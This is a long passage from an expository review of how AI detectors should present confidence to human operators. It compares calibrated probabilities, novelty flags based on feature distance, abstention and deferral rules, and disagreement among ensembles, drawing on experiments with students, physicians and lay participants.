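Several percentages can describe the same detector, and some are easy to misread. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport scanner that raises an alarm for 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of safe bags. If 1 bag in 100 contains a threat, then among 10,000 bags the scanner raises an alarm for 95 of the 100 threats and 495 of the 9,900 safe bags. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real. An officer who reads "95% accurate" as the chance that an alarm is real would greatly overestimate that chance.

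In this example, 95% is both the hit rate, the share of threats that set off the alarm, and the correct rejection rate, the share of safe bags that don't. The 16% is a predictive value, the chance that a bag contains a threat if it sets off the alarm. Operators need the predictive value because they know whether the alarm went off but not whether the bag contains a threat.

Du and colleagues compared these percentages in an experiment with 60 students. In each ten-second trial, the students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target and reported any person who appeared in four drone photographs. They could see only one task at a time. A threat detector sounded an alert when it recognised a person, and the students could check the photographs or rely on the detector. Each student worked with a less reliable and a more reliable detector, and saw one type of percentage throughout. The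 table lists the figure for the less reliable detector first.

| Information shown | Percentages shown | Silences accepted without checking | Average score per trial (maximum 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 74%; 90% | 47%; 80% | 10.58; 12.15 |
| Predictive values (alert, silence) | 54% and 92%; 78% and 97% | 84%; 91% | 10.97; 12.22 |
| Hit rate and correct rejection rate | 87% and 69%; 93% and 89% | 38%; 60% | 9.93; 11.38 |

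When the detector was silent, it was right 92% or 97% of the time, so checking was rarely worthwhile. Students who saw the predictive values came closest to checking that rarely. Those who saw the hit and correct rejection rates checked far more often, which left less time for the joystick task. Their total scores were significantly lower than those of either other group. The type of percentage did not significantly affect how well students detected threats or how often they accepted an alert without checking.

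The overall success rate, a plain average, led to nearly the same total scores as the predictive values. This weakens the claim that an average is useless to operators. But the percentages stayed the same through each block of 50 trials, so the experiment did not test the main advantage of a confidence score, that it changes from case to case.

### How well people use the number

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* did test a number that changed between recommendations, in the experiment with uncrewed vehicles. For 67 of the 131 students, the aid labelled its confidence in each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned in training meant 90% and 60%. The other 64 saw no confidence information. The researchers also varied transparency, meaning how much of the aid's reasoning appeared on the screen. In half of the missions, graphs showed how the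 aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

Showing students the reasoning made them better at telling good advice from bad. They accepted more of the correct advice but rejected incorrect advice no more often than before. They also decided faster and reported a lower workload. Confidence information had no overall effect on any of the outcomes. When the aid was only "somewhat" confident, students took longer to decide and rejected more of both its wrong and its correct advice, but they were not significantly better at telling which recommendations were wrong.

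The aid was right more than half the time at both confidence levels, so neither label was a reason to reject its advice without further evidence. This helps to explain the result. The two labels appeared equally often, so a student who always followed the aid would be right 75% of the time. One who followed it only when it was "highly" confident, and otherwise chose the other vehicle, would be right 90% of the time in half the missions and 40% of the time in the rest, or 65% overall. The label could still show where checking was most useful, but students with 25 seconds and nothing else to do could check every recommendation.

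The paper suggests that confidence information may be more useful when operators have a second task and less time to verify advice. The experiment by Du and colleagues fits this, since the better percentages improved performance on the joystick task but not on detection. A busy operator may therefore benefit from the number mainly as a guide to where to look.

People also use probabilities less efficiently than they could. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, asked 41 students to search simulated radar images for an enemy target. Each image appeared for one second, followed by an aid's confidence (75%, 50% or 25%) that a target was present. On some trials the aid gave no advice. The confidence levels were accurate, so 75% of the images marked 75% contained a target.

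With clear images, students reported a target in an average of 18.4 out of 24 images when the displayed probability of a target was 75%, 12.5 when it was 50% and 8.2 when it was 25%. But they also gave more false alarms at 75%, reporting a target in 63% of empty images, compared with 36% when they had no advice. Together, these figures imply that showing the probability helped, since about 70% of answers were right at 75% and at 25%, compared with about 62% at 50%, where both answers were equally likely. Yet students would have been right 75% of the time if they had ignored the image and always chosen the more probable answer.

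Operators may misunderstand low numbers. A 25% chance of a target is also a 75% chance that there is none, which is useful evidence. In a similar experiment with 115 participants, Spain found signs that people took low confidence to mean that the aid was poor at its job. This led to inappropriate trust when confidence was low. A display that reads "no target: 75%" might avoid the problem.

Changing how confidence is displayed has had mixed results. Price first compared how much attention people needed to read confidence shown as numbers, bars, pie charts, colours, verbal ratings and faces with different expressions. A second experiment tested confidence displays on people choosing a prescription drug plan with the help of an automated adviser. The type of display had no effect on trust, and neither trust nor performance differed from that of a control group that saw no confidence information.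 Price recommends testing any confidence display against a control group before building it into a product, because accurate confidence information is difficult to provide and may bring no benefit.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites similar results from Bartlett and McCarley, whose participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. An aid gave its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage, and none of these formats improved how people used its advice. By contrast, Du and colleagues cite a combat identification study by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson that found an effect of format. People relied on the system more appropriately when the display integrated the reliability information with the identification instead of showing it separately, and when it used a random mesh pattern instead of a pie chart.

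Some operators may not want to weigh a number in a crisis. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, a small study still in progress, pilots gave feedback on two prototype tools for choosing where to divert a flight. They wanted a guarantee that the system was trustworthy and refused to work out, during an emergency, how far to trust it. They seemed to prefer a tool that pointed out relevant information over one that ranked the options. If other pilots share this view, a probability may be more useful while there is still time to plan than in the last minute before a decision.

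### Correcting the number on familiar inputs

The case for showing operators the probability assumes that the number is accurate, but a trained network's scores are often too high even on familiar inputs. Once the network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the logits larger. This moves the scores closer to 1 even if accuracy on new examples doesn't improve.

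Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommend, corrects this after training. Designers freeze the network's weights and run it on a validation set, which contains labelled familiar inputs that it was not trained on. They record the logits and find the constant T that gives the lowest average loss when they divide every logit by it. The loss for each input is −log(p), where p is the rescaled score of the correct answer. The system then uses this T for every input.

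Suppose a detector with two possible answers gives 1,000 validation answers a score of 0.99, but only 900 are right. The best T lowers the score to 0.90, the share of correct answers. This requires dividing the logit by about 2.1, from 4.6 to 2.2, and reduces the average loss from 0.470 to 0.325. A larger T that lowered the scores to 0.80 would overcorrect, and the loss would rise to 0.362.

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change their order, so the detector gives the same answers. The animal classifier with logits of 5, 2 and 1 scored "cat" at 0.936. With T = 2, the three scores become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, and "cat" is still the answer. Temperature scaling therefore improves the percentage on the screen without reducing accuracy.

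A single constant can correct only a general tendency to score too high or too low. If a detector is overconfident at night and underconfident by day, no value of T corrects both. The correction also depends on how common the danger is in the validation set. Suppose half the validation cases involve ice, but in service there is one case with ice for every 100 without. A warning with a calibrated score of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1 in the validation set. Ice is 100 times rarer in service relative to clear conditions, so the odds there are 9 to 100, or a probability of about 8%. Designers can make this adjustment if they know how common ice is in service and if it looks the same there as in the validation set.

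Detectors built on language models may show a different kind of number, called a stated confidence. When a user asks the model how sure it is, it may write "95%" as part of its reply. The model generates this figure in the same way as the rest of the text, so it need not match the probability that the model's logits give to the answer. It may reflect how consistently the model gives an answer more than the chance that the answer is correct, and a model can give the same wrong diagnosis every time. Designers can correct stated figures by comparing them with actual results on familiar inputs. If answers marked 95% are right 80% of the time, the screen should show 80%.

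### The number must fall on novel inputs

McGuirl and Sarter, as Price quotes them, define system confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy". The confidence levels in the experiments with students met this definition because the researchers controlled how often the advice was right at each level. In the radar task, they put targets in 75% of the images marked 75%. A real detector's scores are not guaranteed to match its accuracy on novel inputs. Temperature scaling cannot guarantee this either, because it sets T on familiar inputs and the rescaled scores can still approach 1 far from the training data.

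A displayed probability that stays high on unfamiliar inputs can be worse than the average it replaced. Suppose the icing detector meets a kind of weather absent from its training data. Only half of its warnings are right there, but it still shows 97%. The pilot looks at the wing, sees no ice and divides the odds of ice by 5. The correct probability is now 17%, but a pilot who starts from the displayed 97% gets 87%. A pilot who starts from the 70% average gets 32%, which is much closer. The display would have to show 50% in the new weather for the pilot to get the right answer.

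## The case for warning that the input is unfamiliar

A novelty flag leaves the 97% on the screen and adds a separate warning that the weather is unlike the training data. The pilot still cannot work out that the correct figure is 50%, but now knows that the 97% applies to other conditions and is a poor starting point for any calculation.

### Two questions, two indicators

A confidence score measures how far the leading answer on the detector's list is ahead of the others, assuming that one of them is right. It does not measure whether the input resembles anything in the training data.

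*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a home buyer who asks an aunt what a luxury city home is worth. The aunt is an estate agent who knows rural homes, and she gives a wide price range. She may be unsure because prices vary a lot even among similar homes (aleatoric uncertainty) or because she has no experience with homes like this one (epistemic uncertainty). Seeing more city homes would reduce her epistemic uncertainty but not the variation in prices.

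ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* argues that popular definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty contradict each other. Still, the example shows how a detector can go wrong. It may have as little relevant experience as the aunt and yet give a single, confident answer.

If designers used one number to cover both questions, lowering the score whenever the input is unfamiliar, a score of 50% would have two possible meanings. On an adult's chest X-ray, it could mean that a shadow is borderline, in which case a sharper image might resolve the doubt. A sharper image would not help if the score were low because the X-ray was of a child and the model had learned only from adults.

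An operator also learns more from two indicators than from either alone. A duty officer who sees only "fire, 99%" has no reason to look for another explanation, while "unlike training data" alone gives no clue what to look for. Together, the messages suggest that the scene has the features of a fire but is unusual in some other way, so the officer might check for steam. The unfamiliarity warning is not evidence against a fire, since a new kind of fire could also trigger it. If there is no time to check, the officer should still treat a fire as a real possibility.

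### How to compute a flag

The simplest flag is the one that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, a threshold t on the top score:

flag the input if max(p₁, …, pₙ) < t

This costs almost nothing to compute, but it misses every novel input with a saturated score.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure distance in the network's internal features instead. They run the training examples through the finished network and record the features f(x) that it computes for each one. The average for each class c is the class mean μ_c. They also calculate a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how much each feature normally varies around its class mean and which features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new input from class c is

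d²_c = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The system flags the input if the smallest of these distances is above a threshold. The method works with an existing classifier without retraining.

Suppose a network has only two features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each class. If an input differs from the class mean by a in one feature and b in the other, the formula becomes

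d² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36

Let the class means be (4, 4) for "fire" and (0, 0) for "no fire". If the features of each class follow a normal distribution, about 95% of its members have a squared distance below 6, so 6 is a reasonable threshold. The table shows four inputs, with scores that assume the classes are equally common.

| Features | d² from "fire" | d² from "no fire" | Score for fire | Flag | Interpretation |
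|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4.5, 3.5) | 2.5 | 20.3 | 0.9999 | No | Typical fire |
| (2, 2) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.50 | No | Familiar but borderline |
| (6, 2) | 40.0 | 57.8 | 0.9999 | Yes | Resembles fire more than "no fire", but neither closely |
| (4, 0) | 44.4 | 44.4 | 0.50 | Yes | Equally unlike both |

The inputs (4.5, 3.5) and (6, 2) have the same score because the logit for fire is half the difference between the two squared distances, which is 17.8 for both. Adding the same amount, however large, to both distances does not change the score. The flag depends on the smaller distance itself, which is 2.5 for one input and 40 for the other.

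The example also shows why the correlation matters. The input (6, 2) is unusual because one feature is high while the other is low, whereas in training they rose and fell together. Taken separately, each feature is only two standard deviations from the fire mean. An input at (6, 6), where both features are high, is the same straight-line distance from that mean, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 4.4.

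A distance in the final features still cannot reveal a difference that the network has discarded, such as the one between steam and smoke. Lee and colleagues reduce this risk by combining distances from several layers, since earlier layers may still contain the difference. They also slightly alter each input before measuring it, which helps separate familiar inputs from novel ones. In one test, they gave photographs of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10 and set each method's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The top score caught 32% of the house numbers, the distance in the final features caught 55%, and the full method caught 96%.

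### When a very high score is itself a warning

Lee and colleagues note that an abnormal input can score highly when it lies far from the boundary between the classes. This can mislead people, who usually trust an answer more when its score is higher.

In the invented fire detector, normal readings can't raise the logit above 6, but sunlight in the lens raised it to 14. A logit that high proves that something is wrong with the input. The operator can't see this in the rounded confidence score, so the software has to compare the logit with the highest values from familiar inputs, and flag logits that are too high as well as those that are too low.

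A very high score is also suspicious when the task is too uncertain to justify it. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) asked two radiologists with at least ten years of experience to label 92 chest X-rays that another expert had already labelled for pneumonia. Agreement remained very low even after a meeting to discuss the disputed images. If experts often disagree about such images, a model that scores nearly all of them at 99% is probably overconfident or is using something in the images other than signs of pneumonia.

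A high confidence score is a good reason to trust the model's answer when the input is close to the training data, but a reason to check the answer when the input is far from it.

### How physicians and patients respond

Radensky and colleagues showed mock-ups of a pneumonia aid to four radiologists and four other physicians. Each physician judged 24 chest X-rays while thinking aloud, after two practice images. The aid always gave an answer and a confidence between 50% and 100%, and for "pneumonia" it added a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer. Some screens carried one of four alerts:

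- unusually high confidence (97% to 99%)
- unusually low confidence (53% to 55%)
- an unusual image, represented by X-rays that looked like those of children
- an unusual explanation, with the heat map focused outside the lungs

The high-confidence alert was green and meant the answer deserved more trust, while the other alerts were red. All but one of the physicians wanted the green alert. Several said it made them reconsider when they disagreed with the aid, though one felt it pushed them towards diagnosing pneumonia. No physician saw high confidence presented as a possible sign of trouble, so the study does not show how operators would respond to that warning.

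All four non-radiologists wanted the alert for the children's X-rays, but only one of the four radiologists did. Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists rely more on the aid and so gain more from knowing when it is unreliable. Four of the eight physicians said they disregarded the aid's answer because of the alert. One called the alert "more of a nuisance than anything", and another had to read it several times to understand it. A third objected that "the confidence really says everything that I need to know".

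That last objection is reasonable if confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs, and in at least one of the mock-ups confidence was only 60% for a child's X-ray. The objection is much weaker when confidence is 99%. The researchers also picked the children's X-rays by hand, so the physicians were reacting to a flag that worked perfectly.

A follow-up with 33 radiologists tested whether only the two confidence alerts improved their decisions. Neither alert significantly affected accuracy, and the radiologists did not clearly prefer the aid with alerts. They had little room to improve, since they were right about seven of the eight unusual-confidence images before they saw the aid's answer. The alerts also repeated what the percentage already showed, which a novelty flag would not do. Radensky and colleagues cite a study by Suresh and colleagues that comes closer to testing a novelty flag. In that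 study, information about a model's training data did not make people more accurate on abnormal images, but made them less likely to follow wrong recommendations.

Patients may need the warning more than physicians do, because they collect the data themselves and are less likely to notice an absurd answer. Park, Awadalla and colleagues tested models for skin lesions, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (NeurIPS 2021). The skin model diagnosed every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. The Parkinson's model, which looks for tremors in motion data from people at rest, reported the disease in many recordings of healthy people exercising. A warning based on Mahalanobis distance flagged all the faces but missed most skin images from a different medical collection.

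The researchers then converted the novelty measure into a score from 0 to 100, where 90 or above meant the input was within the normal range. They showed simulated results from the three models to 192 lay participants, with and without this score. Compared with seeing no score, high scores increased participants' trust in the results (an effect of 0.475 on a scale where 1 is the maximum) more than low scores reduced it (0.317). The effects on their willingness to make a medical decision were smaller, at 0.200 for high scores and 0.158 for low ones. Participants also became fairly good at picking out inputs that would get a high score, especially images.

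These results show that lay people can use information about novelty, but not that it improves their decisions. The cases were hypothetical, and the researchers did not measure whether participants chose correctly. They also called the novelty measure a "confidence score" and compared it with showing no score. The experiment therefore does not show whether people can distinguish novelty from probability when a screen displays both.

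### Comparisons between a flag and a probability

Few experiments compare the two directly. Holstein and colleagues note that earlier work on AI advice usually showed people either one kind of uncertainty or an overall figure that did not separate the kinds.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested a related display that shows where a model is strong and weak. In the experiment, 272 people judged whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $80,000. Some had help from a model that was right 80% of the time. One group saw the model's confidence in each answer, another saw its accuracy on similar individuals, and a third saw only its answer. Participants were right 82.5% of the time with the confidence display, 81.5% with the similar-cases display, 79.0% with the answer alone, and 78.0% without the model.

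The researchers chose the model's eight wrong answers so that the displayed figure was low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. When the figure was low, participants' odds of following the wrong answer were about 40% lower with the confidence display than with the answer alone, and 45% lower with the similar-cases display. When it was high, the odds were 2.8 times as great as with the answer alone for the confidence display and 1.9 times as great for the similar-cases display. The differences between the two displays were not statistically significant.

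Both displays therefore helped when they gave a warning and did harm when they gave false reassurance. A novelty flag that fails to appear on a novel input might do similar harm, because operators who know about the flag may take its absence as reassurance. But the experiment tested known weak spots, not novel inputs. A novel input may have no similar cases on which to measure the model's accuracy.

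Lee and Tok (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Aware Task Delegation and Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, come closest to a direct comparison. In their study, 19 health professionals and 10 students assessed videos of stroke patients doing an arm exercise, with advice from a neural network. Each participant saw the network's highest class probability for 14 videos and a confidence score based on distances in its feature space for another 14. With the distance-based score, participants had an 8.20% higher rate of correct decisions and a 7.14% lower rate of changing their answer to a wrong one.

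This is encouraging, but the distance display also included a map of similar past cases, and participants could open images of those patients. These may have helped more than the score. Lee and Tok calculate the score by dividing each distance by a maximum, subtracting the result from 1 and applying a softmax. With two classes and a maximum of 10, distances of 1 and 3 give the nearer class a score of 0.55, and so do distances of 7 and 9. A novelty flag has to reflect the size of the distances, but this score reflects only the difference between them. Only the map could therefore show participants that a case was far from all the others.

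The wording of a flag may also affect how much people heed it. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs using AI predictions. Participants relied less on a prediction when told it was uncertain, but the reduction was smaller when the stated reason was a gap in the model's knowledge than when it was randomness in the data. A flag that only reads "unlike training data" gives the reason that had the weaker effect. Designers could add what this means for the operator, such as "The 99% may not apply to this scene. Check for another cause."

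## The case for withholding the answer

A detector's answer influences how an operator judges a scene, even when a novelty flag warns that the confidence score may not apply. A duty officer who sees "fire, 99%" starts looking for flames and can mistake sunlit steam for smoke. On this argument, a system that is likely to be wrong should show no answer and prompt the officer to look at the scene.

Abstention also means operators don't have to work out how far to trust a tool, which some pilots, as noted earlier, refused to do during an emergency. To show only answers that are good enough to act on, the designers need a rule for which ones to withhold.

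### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow set out the standard rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and referring a case to the operator costs d. If the top answer is right with probability p, showing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Referral is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than d, so the rule is:

withhold the answer if p < 1 − d

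Choosing the option with the lower expected loss in each case also minimizes the total expected loss, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) derives the rule this way. If one error is as bad as 20 referrals, d is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.95. With only two possible answers, the top score is never below 0.5, so referral is never worthwhile if it is more than half as bad as an error.

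For an alarm, false alarms and misses usually carry different losses. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 20 for a miss and 0.5 for a referral, and let p now be the probability of danger. The expected loss is 1 − p for sounding the alarm and 20p for staying silent, so referral has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.025 and 0.5. The system sounds the alarm above this range and stays silent below it.

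Designers may find it hard to set a penalty for a referral. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative in which they set the highest error rate they will accept, and the model answers as many cases as possible without exceeding it.

Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Calibration can help on familiar inputs. In the earlier example, temperature scaling lowered a score of 0.99 to 0.90, so a threshold of 0.95 would now withhold answers that originally scored 0.99.

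### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that gives every right answer a higher score than every wrong one. An ideal detector that is right on 90% of all cases could answer that 90% without error. Its accuracy would fall to 94.7% (0.90 / 0.95) at 95% coverage and to 90% at full coverage. Real detectors give some wrong answers high scores, so they have to withhold many right answers to remove the wrong ones.

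In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured this trade-off on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The classifier got 708 of them wrong, an error rate of 7.08%. The system then withheld answers with high entropy (scores spread over several classes). It answered 84.82% of the images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. These figures imply that it withheld about 1,518 answers, of which 534 were wrong and 984 were right.

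If d is 0.05, including any operator mistakes, the total loss falls from 708 to about 250. If d is above 0.35, answering everything gives a lower total loss.

Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the error rate on answered images would be below 5%. This guarantee holds only if later images come from the same source. In a test on one network and one dataset, a simple measure of distance in the network's features was worse than entropy at finding the classifier's errors, with an AUROC of 82% against 92%. All the images were familiar, so this result is not evidence against using distance to detect unfamiliar images.

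If designers fix the coverage (the share of cases the system answers) instead of the confidence threshold, recalibration barely changes which answers the system withholds. This is because, as Rabanser and Papernot point out, rescaling the scores rarely changes their order.

Withholding also works for some language models. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested six models on scientific claims and biomedical questions. Overall accuracy differed only modestly between the models, but withholding low-confidence answers substantially reduced the error rate.

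### Deferral that takes the operator into account

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every referral, although an operator may be better at some cases than others. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train the system to estimate where the operator will do better. If all errors are equally bad and referral itself carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer when the operator is at least as likely to be right as the detector. A detector that is 90% likely to be right should defer to an operator who is 95% likely to be right on that kind of case. A detector that is only 60% likely to be right should still answer if the operator would be right only half the time.

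Their method adds "defer" to the network's list of outputs and trains it on cases that an expert has also judged. If q is the softmax share of each output, the loss for one case is

−log(q of the correct class) − e × log(q of "defer")

where e is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The network therefore learns to raise the "defer" output on the kinds of case that the expert gets right. Suppose the best class has a 60% chance of being correct and the expert an 80% chance. The loss is lowest when these outputs have shares of 0.33 and 0.44, so the system defers.

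If a simple classifier cannot handle two groups of patients equally well, training it together with the deferral rule also lets it specialise in the group that the expert finds difficult. For a classifier that is already trained, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives a rule that defers when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a set amount.

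Learned deferral needs records of the operator's decisions on similar cases. There may be none for a novel input, in which case the estimate of the operator's skill is as much a guess as the detector's answer.

### An experiment with wildlife photographs

Researchers usually estimate the benefit of deferral from judgements that people made without the system. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether people judge deferred cases differently when they know about the system. They used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, many of which show no animal. A group of models scored each photograph for "animal present", and the system deferred the roughly 1% of photographs whose scores fell within a middle range. The models were right on only 57.7% of the deferred photographs, compared with 97.8% of the others.

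The 198 participants, recruited online, each judged 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the models were right on half of them. Twenty photographs appeared with no message, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. Participants did not know that the system had deferred all 80. The table shows how often participants were right. The figures in the bottom row are estimates from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

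| | Not told of the deferral | Told of the deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56% | about 59% |

Telling participants that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.0 percentage points, while showing them its prediction lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Each effect is averaged over whether participants saw the other message, and both were statistically significant.

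Wrong predictions did the most harm when shown alone. Participants were then right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing, compared with an average of 50.6% under the other three conditions. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on photographs the models got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on the rest. Bondi and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the same photographs being difficult for both people and models. Without any message, participants already agreed with 69.6% of the right predictions but only 44.9% of the wrong ones, so wrong predictions could change more of their answers.

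This is good evidence that seeing a wrong answer biases people towards it, but weaker evidence that a caveat cannot remove the bias. When participants saw a wrong prediction and were told the system had deferred, they did about as well as chance, as they did when the prediction was hidden. Hiding the predictions also lost little here, because they were right only half the time and so carried no useful information. It would lose more if the withheld answers were right 80% of the time. The system deferred only on middling scores, so the experiment did not test wrong answers with saturated scores.

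Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder when told that the model had deferred, but they did not record how long people took. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs also did better when told of the deferral, though the other effects differed. The researchers do not expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks or users. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a trial with clinicians in which withholding answers partly offset the harm from inaccurate advice but led to more missed diagnoses than working without the system.

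### Saturated scores pass the threshold

With d = 0.05 the threshold is 0.95, so the fire detector's score of 0.9975 for sunlit steam passes and the officer sees the wrong answer. Under Chow's rule, the expected loss from showing it is 0.0025, but the actual loss is 1. To withhold it, designers would have to set d below 0.0025, which means treating one error as worse than 400 referrals. The system would then also refer every real fire with the same three cues.

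*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) explains why no fixed threshold on the score is enough. The scores divide all the probability among the classes in the training data. Suppose a detector that names the cause of a haze has learned only "fire" and "dust". If the true probabilities are 4% for fire, 0.01% for dust and 95.99% for steam, the score for fire is 0.04 / 0.0401, or 0.9975.

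The best rule for a mixture of familiar and novel inputs therefore has a second term. In simplified notation, it is:

withhold the answer if (1 − p) + k × r > d

Here p is the probability of the top answer if the input is familiar, and r is how likely this input is among novel inputs divided by how likely it is among familiar ones. The constant k reflects how harmful it is to answer a novel input and how common such inputs are. With d = 0.05, k = 1 and p = 0.9975, the system withholds the answer once r exceeds 0.0475. Without the second term, this is Chow's rule.

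Designers cannot calculate r exactly because they do not know what the novel inputs will be. When only familiar data is available, Narasimhan and colleagues use the output of an existing novelty detector instead. Abstention then relies on the same measurement as a novelty flag, so it fails in the same way if the network has discarded the information that distinguishes steam from smoke.

Theoretical work on changing inputs gives another reason to allow abstention. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a system can have a guarantee against arbitrary changes in its inputs, without assumptions about the structure of those changes, only if it is allowed to abstain. But the system still has to identify which inputs to abstain on.

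Confidence was a poor guide to which answers to withhold when Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial images with artificial cloud, sensor noise and blur (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026). Withholding the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank towards zero as the images got worse. This was partly because average accuracy fell so far, from 84% to 34% at the middle level of cloud, that withholding a tenth of the answers could raise it only to 38% even if every withheld answer was wrong. But confidence also became worse at ranking wrong answers below right ones. The gap between the actual and ideal error rates, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from 0.038 to 0.187.

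Confidence can also stay high when evidence is missing. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the confidence of Google's Gemini changed only modestly when the model received a third as many video frames.

### When a confidence gate helps

A confidence gate lets the system act on an answer only if its score reaches a threshold. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves when raising the threshold never makes the remaining answers less accurate. For any two thresholds a and b, with a below b, the answers scored between a and b must be no more accurate on average than those scored b or higher. The accuracy of all answers scored a or higher is a weighted average of these two groups, so removing the lower-scoring group reduces accuracy only if that group was more accurate.

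Steam in the factory could break this condition. Suppose 1,000 answers score between 0.90 and 0.99, and 930 of them are right. Another 500 score above 0.99, but 100 of those are wrong because the model mistook steam for fire. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 would then lower accuracy from 88.7% to 80%.

The condition held when Doku tested a system that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways:

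| Confidence threshold | Share of cases answered | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

The gate worked, but at 93% accuracy it left staff to handle 97% of cases themselves.

Doku argues that a gate that withholds uncertain answers works when the uncertainty comes from too little data but can fail when the world has changed. The evidence comes from a system that predicts film ratings and bases its confidence on how many ratings it already has for the user and the film. For new users, withholding the least certain 25% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012. When the system was trained on early ratings and tested on later ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 with 10% withheld, then rose to 1.035 with 25% withheld. For users whose tastes had changed, a long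 rating history was no longer a good basis for confidence.

Designers can check Doku's condition on labelled data before they install a gate, but a detector may pass this check on familiar inputs and still fail on novel ones. Resetting the thresholds on recent ratings did not repair the film system, because the order of the confidence scores was wrong. A gate based on disagreement among five models did better in the same test, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001 with 25% of predictions withheld. The film system's failure appeared in only one dataset, and a count of past ratings is not the same as a neural network's score. All the tests used recorded data.

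## The case for showing disagreement among several models

Doku's gate worked better on the film system when it used disagreement among five models instead of confidence. A likely reason is that one model's score cannot show whether another model, equally good on the training data, would have answered differently. If this is right, separately trained models will agree where the data determine the answer and may disagree where the data allow more than one.

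In the fire detector, training never changes the humidity weight, because humidity read 0 in every warehouse recording. Suppose the designers train five copies that are identical except that this weight starts at −14, −9, −3, 2 and 8. All five give the same scores in the warehouse. For sunlit steam in the factory, they score fire at 0.0003, 0.05, 0.95, 0.9997 and 0.999999. A duty officer with only the fifth copy would see 100%, while one with all five would see that three report a fire and two don't.

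Disagreement among models is easy to understand. A patient whose two doctors give opposite diagnoses knows the case is harder than either doctor makes it sound. Designers can also build such a display without examples of novel inputs.

### How a deep ensemble works

The standard method comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train several networks, five by default, on the whole training set. Each network starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different random order. The ensemble's score for a class is the average of the members' scores.

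A common way to make models differ more is to train each one on its own random sample of the data, but this made results worse in one set of tests. A sample as large as the original set, drawn with repeats allowed, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

Averaging also improves accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. To try the method on unfamiliar inputs, the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The ensemble's confidence on the letters fell as they averaged more networks. The members disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit, and agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

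### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

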